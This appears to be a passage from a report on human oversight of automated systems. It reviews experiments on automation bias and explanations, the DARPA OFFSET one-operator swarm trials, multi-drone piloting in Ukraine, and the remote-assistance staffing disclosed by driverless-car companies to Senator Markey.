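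Whether that is a good trade depends on how often the advice is right. Cummings and Guerlain cite an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder on pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Pilots with accurate advice did better than pilots with none, and pilots with wrong advice did worse. As an invented example, suppose operators choose correctly 80% of the time without advice, 95% with correct advice and 50% with wrong advice. Correct advice then adds 15 percentage points and wrong advice subtracts 30, so the software has to be right more than two-thirds of the time to improve decisions on average. If its errors fall in the most serious cases, it has to be right even more often.

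Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran a much larger experiment, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, to test who is most open to advice. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge from an aircraft's shape whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, participants had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice, randomly right or wrong, from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

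Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. With AI advice, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. People who got every practice round wrong changed more than 25% of their answers after AI advice, compared with 18% for those who got every round right.

Changing an answer after seeing a machine's advice can improve it, because the advice may be right. Among people with low practice scores, the share of changes that improved the answer rose from about half to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased. People who change their answers most often are therefore not necessarily the most biased.

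Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared their mistakes with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They looked only at the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against a guide to the aircraft's features. Cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of these rounds and survey participants in 9.0%, counting rounds with correct advice as well as wrong advice. For rounds with wrong advice alone, a statistical model that adjusts for differences between the groups gives 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for survey participants.

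Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI may explain the difference. But the cadets also got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, little better than guessing between two answers. Someone who can't tell the aircraft apart has little reason to resist advice. The difference remains after adjusting for practice scores, although five rounds are only a rough measure of skill. The two surveys also took place three years apart.

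The figures for rejecting correct advice are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues report rates of 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public, and conclude that people rejected correct advice far more often than they followed wrong advice. But these are shares of all the AI rounds, and the advice was correct in only about half of them. If every case were a real rejection, people would have rejected about 90% of the correct advice. The count probably includes many people who had nothing to change because their first answer was already right. The experiment is therefore better evidence about over-reliance than about under-reliance.

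The cadets changed 8.5% of their answers when the adviser was described as having "undergone extensive testing and training", compared with 4.6% when it was described as still being tested. The public's rates barely differed between the two descriptions, at 11.7% and 11.4%. Displaying how well the software has performed on similar fires may therefore help trained operators more than untrained ones.

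### When errors are rare

In the aircraft experiments, the advice was wrong about half the time, but a wildfire operator might see hundreds of correct recommendations for every wrong one. Psychologists have studied how such rarity affects people searching pictures for a target, such as a weapon in a suitcase X-ray. They found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and they call this the prevalence effect.

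*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that Wolfe and colleagues first measured this effect in a laboratory search task. The miss rate rose from 7% to 30% when target prevalence fell from 50% to 1%. Later researchers found the effect with road hazards, moving objects, mammograms and pictures of skin lesions.

Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites experiments that found this effect in trained radiologists and US airport security officers, who both look for very rare targets. In North America, only three or four of every 1,000 women screened have breast cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage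 screeners. Rarity can't explain all of those misses, because some tumours are hard to see and people may hide weapons well.

Searchers may miss rare targets for several reasons. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that people who repeatedly answer "nothing there" can get into the habit of giving that answer too quickly. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared searches with 10% and 50% target prevalence in 60 people, and attributed most of the misses to mind wandering. That would be a serious problem on long, quiet watches, since operators in the four-hour experiment were distracted almost half the time.

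For an operator who almost always sees correct recommendations, the rare target is the wrong one. Judging a recommendation differs from searching a picture, so the exact miss rates may not carry over. But a review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, points in the same direction: people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. If Wolfe's miss rates did apply, 1,000 recommendations would turn out as follows:

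| | Wrong recommendations | Share missed | Wrong ones approved | Wrong ones caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software often wrong | 500 | 7% | 35 | 465 |
| Software rarely wrong | 10 | 30% | 3 | 7 |

The better software is still much safer, with three wrong approvals instead of 35, but the person catches a smaller share of its errors. If a control room tested its operators on a set of examples in which half were wrong, it would measure a miss rate of about 7% and expect them to catch 93% of errors, when in service they might catch only 70%.

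The prevalence effect can also cause under-reliance. A channel reserved for serious but unlikely events would show the operator mostly false alarms, so a real fire would be the rare target. An operator who has correctly dismissed 99 evacuation alerts may be too quick to dismiss the next one when it is real.

The tendency to miss rare targets is hard to remove. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including making people answer more slowly and having two people search together. People detected more rare targets only when they were given short bursts of searches in which targets were common and they learned at once whether they were right. These bursts also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested catch trials, which are extra pictures that contain a known target, and found that screeners detected no more cancers with them than when two people screened each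 case.

A control room could copy the bursts by starting each shift with a few minutes of old recommendations, many of them wrong, and showing the operator the right answer after each. The operator would probably catch more errors but also reject more correct recommendations. That may be worthwhile for crew dispatches but not for evacuations, where rejecting a correct recommendation can lead to deaths.

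### Reasons and explanations

Designers often try to improve people's judgement by showing them more of the basis for a recommendation. Human factors researchers use the term agent transparency for displays that show what the software recommends, why, and how uncertain the recommendation is.

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) tested three displays with people who gave orders to a mixed team of uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended a first-choice plan and a back-up. One display showed only the basic plans, another added the agent's reasoning, and the third added both its reasoning and its uncertainty. In three out of eight missions, the first choice was wrong because the agent lacked information, such as the commander's intent.

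As the display became more transparent, participants chose the correct plan more often and trusted the agent more, with no increase in response time or workload. This is encouraging for the wildfire watch, which also involves plans for several vehicles. But the agent was wrong in three missions out of eight, so participants had a strong reason to read its explanations. An operator may stop reading explanations from software that is wrong only once in 500 recommendations.

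Explanations written in fluent prose have produced less encouraging results. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, had 308 people answer difficult factual questions with the help of an AI system, half of whose answers were wrong. The answer appeared alone, with an explanation, with links to sources, or with both:

| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
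|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Links to sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and links | 80% | 77% |

People agreed with so many wrong answers partly because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. The differences between the rows therefore matter more than the percentages. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Links increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. When the AI was wrong, adding an explanation to the links removed most of the links' benefit.

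Experience may not protect people from a persuasive explanation. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with members of the public on decisions about tutoring. When the AI's suggestion was wrong and had no explanation, tutors got 66% of the answers wrong and the public 76%. Written reasoning increased over-reliance, while highlighting parts of the text had no notable effect. With written reasoning alone, tutors no longer did significantly better than the public.

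An explanation can persuade people even when it contradicts its own conclusion. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, one wrong answer stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave population figures that put the share at about half. People agreed with 70% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83% of those whose explanations were consistent.

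### Showing what each source concluded

A display can show the separate judgements behind a conclusion instead of explaining it. On the wildfire watch, it could show the software's conclusions from the ordinary camera, the thermal camera and both together. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, tested this with used cars. An AI model judged whether the asking price was reasonable, using the photographs alone, the written specifications alone and both together. All 240 participants saw the judgement based on both, and half also saw the two separate ones.

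With the separate judgements, participants followed correct advice more often (74.7% instead of 69.8%) but rejected wrong advice less often (35.8% instead of 41.9%). The display made them more willing to agree with the AI but no better at recognising its mistakes. It changed their behaviour when the two judgements agreed, but had little effect when the judgements conflicted.

Mishra and colleagues had selected the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the two judgements agreed. Agreement was therefore no evidence that the AI was right, though participants could reasonably expect it to be, because agreement between independent sources normally is good evidence. Agreement among the three drones that photographed the same roof also adds nothing, so a message such as "three drones report smoke" could be persuasive for no good reason. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing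 separate judgements only when they conflict and telling people what the conflict means for the system's reliability, but they haven't tested this.

The experiment also shows that human review can make decisions worse. Participants were right 62% to 67% of the time, depending on the display, but would have been right 75% of the time if they had accepted every recommendation. They corrected a mistake by the AI in 9.7% of cases and overruled a correct judgement in 20.8%. An experienced incident commander may well do better than participants who were estimating car prices, but a control room should measure whether its commanders do.

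### Available, opened and used

The evidence record lets an authorised person trace a recommendation back to the original pictures. This improves a decision only if the evidence is available, the person opens it, and what they see changes their mind when the recommendation is wrong. People can fail at either of the last two steps.

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants opened at least one source in only 22% to 28% of the cases that offered links, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened any. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open them. Opening a source may not explain the whole difference, because people who chose to do so may have been more careful anyway. Those who opened a source also took about twice as long, at 2.1 minutes instead of 1.1.

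Some participants wrote that an answer seemed more credible simply because it had links. This could be dangerous in a control room, where an incident commander might trust an evacuation recommendation because it has a long evidence record that nobody has opened.

Many more people look at evidence when it is on the same screen. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess an AI system's verdicts on eight claims, half of them wrong. For each claim, participants could open two documents inside the interface with a click. About 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. The convenient layout may not explain the whole difference from the experiment with links, because participants may also have taken the task more seriously since it involved checking facts for publication.

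Explanations again discouraged people from opening all the documents. Of the participants who received no explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% to 57% of those who received one, depending on whether it justified the verdict or described the system's uncertainty. However, people with an explanation did not use significantly more wrong verdicts. Across the groups, participants used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones.

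These figures look much better than those of Kim and colleagues, but the experiment can't show that the documents were responsible, because every participant had access to them. Participants who were unsure could also easily choose to "do more research" instead of using a verdict. An incident commander with 12 minutes to approve an evacuation may not have that choice.

The experiments measured different parts of the path from evidence to decision:

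| Experiment | Evidence or reasons available | Record of what people opened | Record of the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cummings and Guerlain | Missile data for everyone, with or without a ranking | No | Missile chosen |
| Horowitz and Kahn; Kahn and colleagues | Aircraft pictures for everyone | No | Answers before and after advice |
| Mercado and colleagues | Plans, with or without reasons and uncertainty | No, it was all on display | Plan chosen |
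| *AI Knows Best?* | Suggestions, with or without reasoning and highlighting | No | Final answer |
| Mishra and colleagues | Photographs and specifications for everyone, separate judgements for half | No | Final answer |
| Kim and colleagues | Links with half of the answers | Yes | Final answer |
| Warren and colleagues | Documents for everyone | Yes | Verdict used or not |

Only the two aircraft experiments recorded each person's answer before and after the advice, so only they could observe people changing their minds. None of the eight experiments in the table recorded all three of the person's initial answer, what the person then opened, and whether the answer changed. A control room could collect all three, since its software can log every click and ask for a provisional decision.

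For the wildfire watch, the results support putting the strongest original picture on the first screen, next to the recommendation, with any written explanation below it. The picture should come with its source and time. Warren and colleagues removed the source names from their documents, and some participants judged credibility by whether a document contained statistics. An operator might likewise find a precise-looking figure such as "87% smoke" credible, even if it came from a drone with a dirty lens.

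### Reaching one robot in a swarm

Operators may also need to check the individual vehicles behind a summary. A display that shows 40 sensing drones as one shaded area is easy to read, but it can hide a drone whose camera has failed. If that drone was the only one watching the north slope, a "no smoke detected" message would be misleading.

Experiments with robot swarms show why designers want both group and individual controls. In *Omnipotent Virtual Giant for Remote Human-Swarm Interaction* (2019), people divided 50 robots among several tasks by moving them individually or by drawing virtual walls that redirected many at once, which reduced the need to guide robots one by one. *Mixed-Granularity Human-Swarm Interaction* (2019) compared two ways for ten people to have robots carry an object: steering up to four robots by hand, or using an interface that also let them move a virtual version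 of the object and leave the robots to work out how to follow. The combined interface worked better than only steering robots by hand, and people could still take control of a single robot if something went wrong.

*Designing Effective Human-Swarm Interaction Interfaces* (2025) describes a tablet display that keeps every robot visible and uses colour to show which are active, trapped or disabled. Its 31 users could free a trapped robot by swiping near it. Swiping is quick, but it pushes every robot in the area, including those that were working properly.

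These experiments tested how people direct robots, but not how they judge a swarm's recommendations. A useful experiment would hide one faulty drone among 40 and measure how often operators find it before they approve an action based on the swarm's reports. Until someone runs that experiment, a cautious design would let the operator open any shaded area to see the drones in it, and automatically mark places that no working camera covers.

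### Judging before seeing the advice

If people see the machine's answer first, they may look only for reasons to agree with it. One remedy, called cognitive forcing, is to make people commit to their own answer before seeing the software's recommendation. Mishra and colleagues write that earlier research found cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance but required more effort. In the aircraft experiments, every participant answered first, so the results can't show how much this helped.

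Answering first added little time in those experiments, because participants had at most ten seconds to identify an aircraft. But suppose an operator reviewing an evacuation needs two extra minutes to study the pictures and record a provisional decision, so the review takes 12 minutes instead of ten. In the earlier queueing example, with one such review an hour, the average wait for any request would rise from 3 minutes 55 seconds to 6 minutes 13 seconds. If the fire will block the road in 12 minutes, the longer review would use up all the time available, even if the operator started at once.

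Committing to an answer could also make people reluctant to change it. An operator who has decided that the haze is dust may stick to that judgement even when the software correctly identifies smoke. The method therefore suits serious recommendations when there is time to spare, such as sending a crew to a remote hot spot when the road will stay open for an hour. Using it for every relay move would add work for almost no benefit.

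When time is short, one person could review the recommendation as usual while a second judges the pictures without seeing it. This needs more staff but adds little delay. If the two disagree, the display should show the incident commander exactly what they disagree about, because the participants in the used-car experiment saw conflicting judgements and carried on as before.

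## Field exercises and military use of one-operator swarms

In November 2021, at the last of six field exercises in DARPA's OFFSET programme (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), one person at a time directed a large swarm of small drones and wheeled robots around a mock town at Fort Campbell, a US Army base. The programme considered teams of up to 250 robots. An expert user could send out about 100 vehicles over a two-hour shift, some of them simulated, while software chose most of the vehicles and other people did much of the remaining work. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) answers its title question with "Yes!", and Oregon State University repeats the claim in the headline *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, but the evidence supports only the narrower result described here.

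### How one person commanded the swarm

The team behind this swarm, led by the defence contractor Raytheon BBN, used cheap vehicles costing about $750 to $3,900 each. A typical mission was to search the town for clues, find an important target and secure it. Printed tags, similar to QR codes, stood for civilians, enemies, explosives and clues. Some tags had a Bluetooth device that could "neutralise" a robot, which then had to stop its task until a "medic" revived it.

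A shift went roughly as follows:

1. Before the shift, the team wrote a mission plan in several phases and tried it out in a simulator.
2. The commander loaded the plan and triggered its first phase, which sent vehicles to survey buildings all over the town.
3. As the robots found tags, the commander triggered later phases or issued new group orders, called tactics, such as surveying one building or surrounding it.
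4. A program called the dispatcher chose nearby vehicles with the right equipment for each tactic. The commander could also name a labelled group or pick vehicles one by one.
5. The vehicles planned their own routes and tried to resolve blockages themselves. Drones flew back when they finished a task or ran low on power.

Oregon State University quotes Adams comparing the commander to an American football quarterback, who selects a play and makes minor adjustments to it. When the commander gives orders to groups in this way, a larger fleet takes barely more effort to command.

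The commander worked in an upstairs room without a view of the swarm and wore a virtual-reality headset that showed the town as a three-dimensional model. Vehicles carrying out the same tactic shared a colour, and pointing at one brought up its battery level, radio link, equipment, current task and planned route. Panels at the commander's sides listed the tactics in progress and the hazards found so far. The software hid tags that were unlikely to matter, but the commander could display them all.

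### Estimating workload from the body

The researchers wanted to measure workload without interrupting the commanders too often. A chest strap recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone recorded speech, and a meter recorded room noise. Every five seconds, neural networks estimated from these readings how much thinking, listening, speaking and physical effort the job required. The software combined these estimates and a value for visual workload into a score from 0 to 100, and classed scores of 60 or more as overload. The commanders also rated their own workload, stress and fatigue about every ten minutes.

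The score has errors in both directions. An eye tracker would not fit under the headset, so the researchers did not measure visual workload. They instead added an average value from a model of a different job, supervising one remotely piloted aircraft. The score therefore could not rise when the commander had more to look at, although one of the two commanders considered vision the largest part of the workload. The noise meter failed during every shift, and the researchers filled the gaps with random values based on the readings they had.

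Stress probably had the opposite effect and raised the score, because it increases heart rate and breathing rate. At the start of the most stressful shift, the software estimated the commander's physical workload at 61 out of 100, while the commander rated it 18. Adams and colleagues conclude that stress had inflated the estimate, since the commander wasn't active enough to be physically overloaded.

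### When overload occurred

The researchers collected 22.5 hours of data from two commanders over twelve shifts. Rain moved four of these shifts to a hotel conference room, where the commanders used only simulated vehicles. Of 12,181 usable workload estimates, 377 (3.1%) reached the overload level. The paper gives 3.2%, apparently because the researchers divided by the number of normal estimates instead of the total.

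The abstract nevertheless says the commanders "frequently" crossed the overload threshold. Both descriptions are fair, because overload occurred in eight of the twelve shifts but totalled only about 31 minutes, counting each estimate as five seconds. The longest continuous period lasted four minutes and 15 seconds. In Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*, Adams adds that overload lasted "just for a few minutes at a time".

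The overall percentage conceals large differences between shifts, and the size of the fleet doesn't explain them:

| Shift | Commander measured | Vehicles available | Estimates classed as overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November, 13:00, indoors | First | 80 simulated | 0.9% |
| 11 November, 15:00, indoors | First | 26 simulated | 9.5% |
| 13 November | First | 74 physical, 20 simulated | 2.2% |
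| 16 November | Second | 91 physical, 30 simulated | 7.7% |
| 17 November, 12:00 | Second | Changed repeatedly, up to 125 | 6.1% |
| 18 November, 10:00 | Second | 27 physical | 2.3% |
| 18 November, 13:30, two commanders | First | 140 physical, 50 simulated | 0% |

On 11 November, the same commander was overloaded about ten times as often with 26 simulated vehicles as with 80. The shifts had different missions and faults, so we can't conclude from them that a smaller fleet is harder to manage. But a staffing rule based only on the number of vehicles would have predicted these results badly.

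The shift on 16 November was a demonstration for distinguished visitors, so the team planned to launch every working vehicle at once and keep as many moving as possible. The simultaneous launch left many vehicles blocking one another's paths. The commander would normally have given them time to sort this out, but stepped in early to get the swarm moving. During those 35 minutes, 16% of the estimates reached overload, compared with about 5% afterwards. The extra work therefore came partly from the pace the team had chosen for the demonstration.

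Both commanders said that selecting individual vehicles also added to their workload, and one said it left no attention for higher-level tasks. In some shifts, the dispatcher could assign both real and simulated drones to the same tactic, so one commander had to search the launch area for simulated drones and start only those, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew nearby. This commander felt "red lined" whenever the automatic choice of vehicles was unreliable and they had to send orders by hand.

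Outdated position data also caused problems. When the radio network became congested, the map fell at least half a minute behind, and the team kept sending orders without knowing where the vehicles were.

The longest period of overload came on 17 November. After repeated network failures, the team had restarted the system with only 30 simulated vehicles, and the commander was trying to get orders through to them. The second-longest came on the visitors' day, when the same commander was trying to work out how many vehicles were still active, how many were neutralised and how many needed new batteries. An accurate display of those three totals might have helped more than a smaller swarm.

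For the wildfire watch, these findings mean that a fleet can be easy to supervise until its automation fails. Suppose the operator needs 20 seconds to send ten drones to a valley as a group. If the software can no longer choose the drones and the operator needs 20 seconds for each, the same order takes more than three minutes. A control room staffed for the 20-second order needs a plan for the longer one, such as a colleague on call or a rule for which drones should return home.

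### Did one person supervise 100 robots?

The figure of 100 includes simulated vehicles, and the vehicles weren't all working at the same time. On the visitors' day, the commander sent out 103 different vehicles during a two-hour shift, but only 91 physical vehicles were available, so at least 12 were simulated. The drones had to return for new batteries after 10 to 20 minutes, and many vehicles were neutralised soon after they set out. In the first 35 minutes, the commander deployed 74 different physical vehicles, many of them more than once.

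The next day, the same commander had more than 100 vehicles carrying out tasks at once, and the workload estimates stayed mostly in the normal range. But all of those vehicles were simulated, so unlike real drones, they always carried out their orders and never blocked one another. Later in that shift, in the strongest wind the team had flown in, real drones of the oldest model began falling out of the sky, and the commander hurried to call the rest of them back.

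The largest deployment, of 110 different vehicles on 18 November, had two commanders. They divided their part of the town into a western and an eastern half and could talk to each other directly. The commander monitored by sensors never reached overload and felt that sharing the work had lowered the workload. The second commander, who also ran the mission plan, felt a higher workload than usual because of the extra conversation and having to work out who had caused what near the boundary. The researchers had no measurements for the second commander, so the 0% in the table covers only the first.

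Both commanders had helped develop the system. They joined the project in 2017 and used the virtual-reality interface for three to eight hours a week. A newly trained soldier or firefighter would probably find the same swarm harder to command, though nobody tested this at Fort Campbell.

The phrase "one person" also leaves out the rest of the team. Only the commander entered orders for the swarm, but another team member told the commander which plans and tactics to issue, for example to survey a particular building. Other people watched for safety, changed batteries and set up the dispatcher, and someone walked through the launch area with a device that revived neutralised drones.

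A second OFFSET team gave these jobs separate names. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) divides the human work into five roles, two of them in the field. The swarm commander follows the mission on the software but doesn't directly command the swarm. A swarm operator turns the plan into tactics, while a health engineer monitors the radio network and the state of each vehicle. The operator can ask the engineer to investigate a fault or take command of a single robot. This help would have relieved the Fort Campbell commanders of some of their most demanding work, but it would also have lowered the ratio of robots to people.

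Adams and colleagues write that the commanders completed their missions, but they mainly report workload estimates and counts of vehicles and orders. They state no standard for performance, such as the share of tags found within an hour, so the exercise can't establish how many vehicles one person can supervise. It does show that two experienced people could stay in charge of a very large swarm without being overloaded for long.

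### Tags instead of difficult judgements

The tags made the commander's decisions much easier than real ones. Once a robot's camera had read a tag correctly, the software could look up whether it stood for a civilian or an enemy. In a real town, the commander might have to judge from a camera image whether a person in a doorway was holding a rifle or a broom.

Adams and colleagues acknowledge that false identifications, or a display of the software's confidence, might increase the commander's workload. The commander had to rely on the icon on the map because live video wasn't available. The teams had tried video in earlier exercises and found it of little use outdoors, because the pictures were poor, bandwidth was limited and vehicles often lost their connection. Inside buildings, the robots had no connection at all.

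*Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) describes one team's robots in a DARPA underground-exploration contest whose rules allowed only one human supervisor. The robots had to recognise objects themselves, and the team designed them to need very little human help, with a fixed process for passing their findings to the organisers. At the first event, the supervisor noticed that the robots sometimes reported the wrong type of object or the wrong location, which created extra work. The supervisor's workload also rose substantially as the fleet grew, until the team improved the interface.

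Adams and colleagues suggest that such swarms could be used in future to find and track wildfires. Their results are encouraging for the routine part of a wildfire operator's job, sending drones out and keeping them working. But nobody at Fort Campbell had to make the consequential decisions, such as whether smoke was real or whether a village should evacuate.

### Several drones to one pilot in Ukraine

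Outside exercises, one person per drone is still common. According to a guest commentary published by RUSI, a British defence research institute, even that is unusually few people. Most of the cheap, reusable drones in Ukraine have one operator each, while other forces typically need several people for one uncrewed system. Some older military drones need 150 to 200 people each, including maintenance and targeting crews.

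RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* describes current technology as "Single Operator, Multi-Platform", meaning that one person runs several drones, but the drones don't yet work out a shared response to new situations as a true swarm would. Forces have demonstrated swarms in live-fire trials but haven't used them on a meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields.

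Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian drone unit that operates along the entire front line, is an example of the simpler arrangement. In August 2026, Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers* reported that the unit uses route-planning software to assign up to five heavy bomber drones to one pilot. A target may be 35 to 60 kilometres from the launch site, more than 25 minutes' flight each way. Without the software, a mass raid would need a pilot for every drone, and the pilots would spend most of their time on the journey. With it, one pilot connects to each bomber for a few minutes to line up its strike.

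The fan-out equation shows why this is possible. Suppose each strike takes four minutes of the pilot's time and each bomber flies itself for the other 50 minutes, there and back. One pilot could in theory serve about 13 bombers in turn. But if five bombers reached their targets together, the last would wait 16 minutes for the pilot, probably within range of enemy fire. The software therefore has to space out the arrivals, and a delay to one bomber could disrupt the strikes that follow.

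The pilot still handles each strike individually, so the software saves travelling time but leaves the judgement about the target to the pilot. Whether a few minutes is enough for that judgement depends on what the pilot can see and on the rules about human judgement over the use of force.

It is hard to tell how much the arrangement has contributed to the unit's results. According to LB.ua (2026), a Ukrainian news site, the pilots of Lasar's Group had destroyed equipment worth $14 billion by April 2026. That total covers all their missions, including those where each drone had its own pilot.

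Some claims about more autonomous drones come only from the companies that make them. Sine Engineering, a Ukrainian developer, argues that one automated attack drone could replace up to ten simpler ones on difficult missions. Its chief executive estimates that the automated drone would cost $2,000 to $3,000, compared with about $700 for a drone that a pilot flies at night with automatic target lock. At those prices, the automated drone would have to replace three to five of the simpler ones to save money, unless the pilots' time it saved was worth the extra equipment cost.

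Swarmer, another company whose software Ukrainian forces use, lets the drones make more of the decisions. SAN's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces* describes a reconnaissance drone that maps the route and bombers that decide among themselves which goes first. Swarmer says people approve the strikes. These missions have stayed small, and early ones overloaded the radio network, which was also a weak point at Fort Campbell.

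In Defense One (2025), Swarmer's chief argues that computers can collaborate on a much wider scale than people, and the article describes a future in which ordinary soldiers could give a swarm basic instructions without training as drone pilots. Swarmer designed its software for up to 690 drones, but a typical mission in 2025 used three drones and a crew of three (an operator, a planner and a navigator). The software may have made the attack faster or harder to jam, but using three people for three drones doesn't save personnel.

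### The Pentagon's software for mixed fleets

For years, the US military has tried to let one person command several aircraft. *GURU* reports that a DARPA programme called CODE demonstrated one mission commander supervising several cooperating aircraft, including in trials without communications or GPS. A newer Pentagon programme, the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, aims to do this with vehicles of different types and manufacturers.

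In January 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, announced a $100 million prize challenge for software that turns a commander's spoken, written or touch instructions into orders for autonomous vehicles (DIU, 2026). The commander would state the desired effect, constraints, timing and priorities in plain language. Companies must pass a series of increasingly difficult tests, and those that fail one are eliminated.

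On 19 November 2026, the Pentagon announced that it had advanced the programme. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports that the software is meant to let one operator direct a mixed fleet across several domains, such as air and sea. An official said the programme was building capabilities that reduce the operator's workload, but the announcement gives no workload measurements and no number of vehicles. The Pentagon will publish the results only when the challenge is complete.

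Plain-language orders could save the time that the Fort Campbell commanders spent in menus, but they could introduce a new kind of mistake. An order to "watch the bridge and keep clear of the houses" doesn't specify how far from the houses to stay, or what to do if the only good view is from above a roof. The software has to fill in those details, and the operator may not learn what it chose until the drones are in position. The general in charge of the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group says that the human must always understand what the system is doing and why. An exercise could test this by giving the software an ambiguous order, letting it choose the wrong vehicles, and measuring how long the operator takes to notice.

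## Driverless cars and delivery drones in service

In February 2026, the driverless-taxi company Waymo disclosed that it had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any given time and a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per agent (*Advice, not control*, 2026). These figures describe a commercial service that runs day and night and provides over 400,000 rides a week, so they might seem better evidence of how many vehicles one person can supervise than a two-hour shift at Fort Campbell.

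Waymo's agents respond to requests from cars rather than continuously monitoring a car or a group of cars. A car's software sends a request when it meets an ambiguous situation. An available agent answers, then waits for the next request from any car. This is much like a telephone helpline, where having 70 staff and 3,000 customers doesn't mean that each member of staff supervises 43 customers.

Some of the 3,000 cars will also be charging, parked or under repair at any moment. Waymo's cars drive over four million miles a week, or about 24,000 an hour. If a car in service averages 15 miles an hour, which is only a guess, about 1,600 are on the road at once, or 23 per agent.

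Neither ratio measures how much help the cars need, but Waymo's totals set an upper limit. Seventy agents can provide 4,200 minutes of work an hour, and the cars complete about 2,400 rides an hour, so agents can spend at most about 1.8 minutes on the average ride. The real figure must be lower, because agents need free time to answer promptly and the 70 include the team that deals with collisions. With the same ratio of 43 to 1, agents would be busy 5% of the time if the average ride took five seconds of an agent's time, and 57% of the time if it took a minute.

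### What seven companies told a senator

On 3 February 2026, US senator Edward Markey sent seven companies 14 questions about their remote staff. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven refused to disclose how often these staff help the vehicles. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) wrote only that the frequency varies for Aurora's driverless trucks. Waymo gave the senator the same two totals it had published, but withheld its ratio of operators to vehicles as confidential. The figure of 43 is therefore calculated from public totals, and Waymo may use a different figure to plan its staffing.

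The companies' letters and later correspondence with the senator's office contain some other details:

| Company | What remote staff may do | Staffing and shifts | One-way transmission delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | 12-hour shifts | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Suggest a driving choice or approve the car's own | "Relatively small number" of staff; shifts of 7¾ hours | 100–140 milliseconds; 500 at worst |
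| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another path | One centre, in Las Vegas | 300 milliseconds to the agent, 80 back |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | All in the US | 200 milliseconds |
| Tesla | Advise, change the car's path or, as a last resort, drive it at up to 10 mph | 7½ hours of active work per shift | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | Answer questions or suggest a path | About 70 on duty; nine-hour shifts | 150 milliseconds from US centres, 250 from abroad |
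| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | Several US centres | 333 milliseconds at worst |

The senator's office treats transmission delays as a serious risk and cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Such delays matter for Tesla, whose staff can drive a car remotely, but much less when staff only give advice, because the car keeps control while it waits and a person needs far longer than 300 milliseconds to understand a street scene. Waymo wrote that the average time from request to answer is "a matter of seconds". None of the companies disclosed how long a request waits at the busiest time of the year, which would better show whether they have enough staff.

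Waymo argues that the number of requests is a poor measure of how well its cars drive, because the cars send some requests even when they could proceed confidently and resolve the vast majority before an agent answers. This is a fair objection to using the raw count, but Waymo also withheld the number of requests that needed an answer.

The kind of help that cars need also changes. Motional reports in its letter that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6% now, because the software has become better at changing lanes and avoiding obstacles. As software takes over the easy cases, the remaining ones may take people longer, so a company that halves its requests for help may not be able to halve its staff.

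Zoox's letter describes the most direct safeguard against overload. The company tracks how busy its remote staff are in real time. If they get too busy, it can call in more staff, move work to another centre or make fewer robotaxis available. Few other supervisors can shrink their fleet when they get busy, though doing so doesn't help cars that are already stuck.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark on major roads, police directed traffic, and the city advised residents to stay at home.

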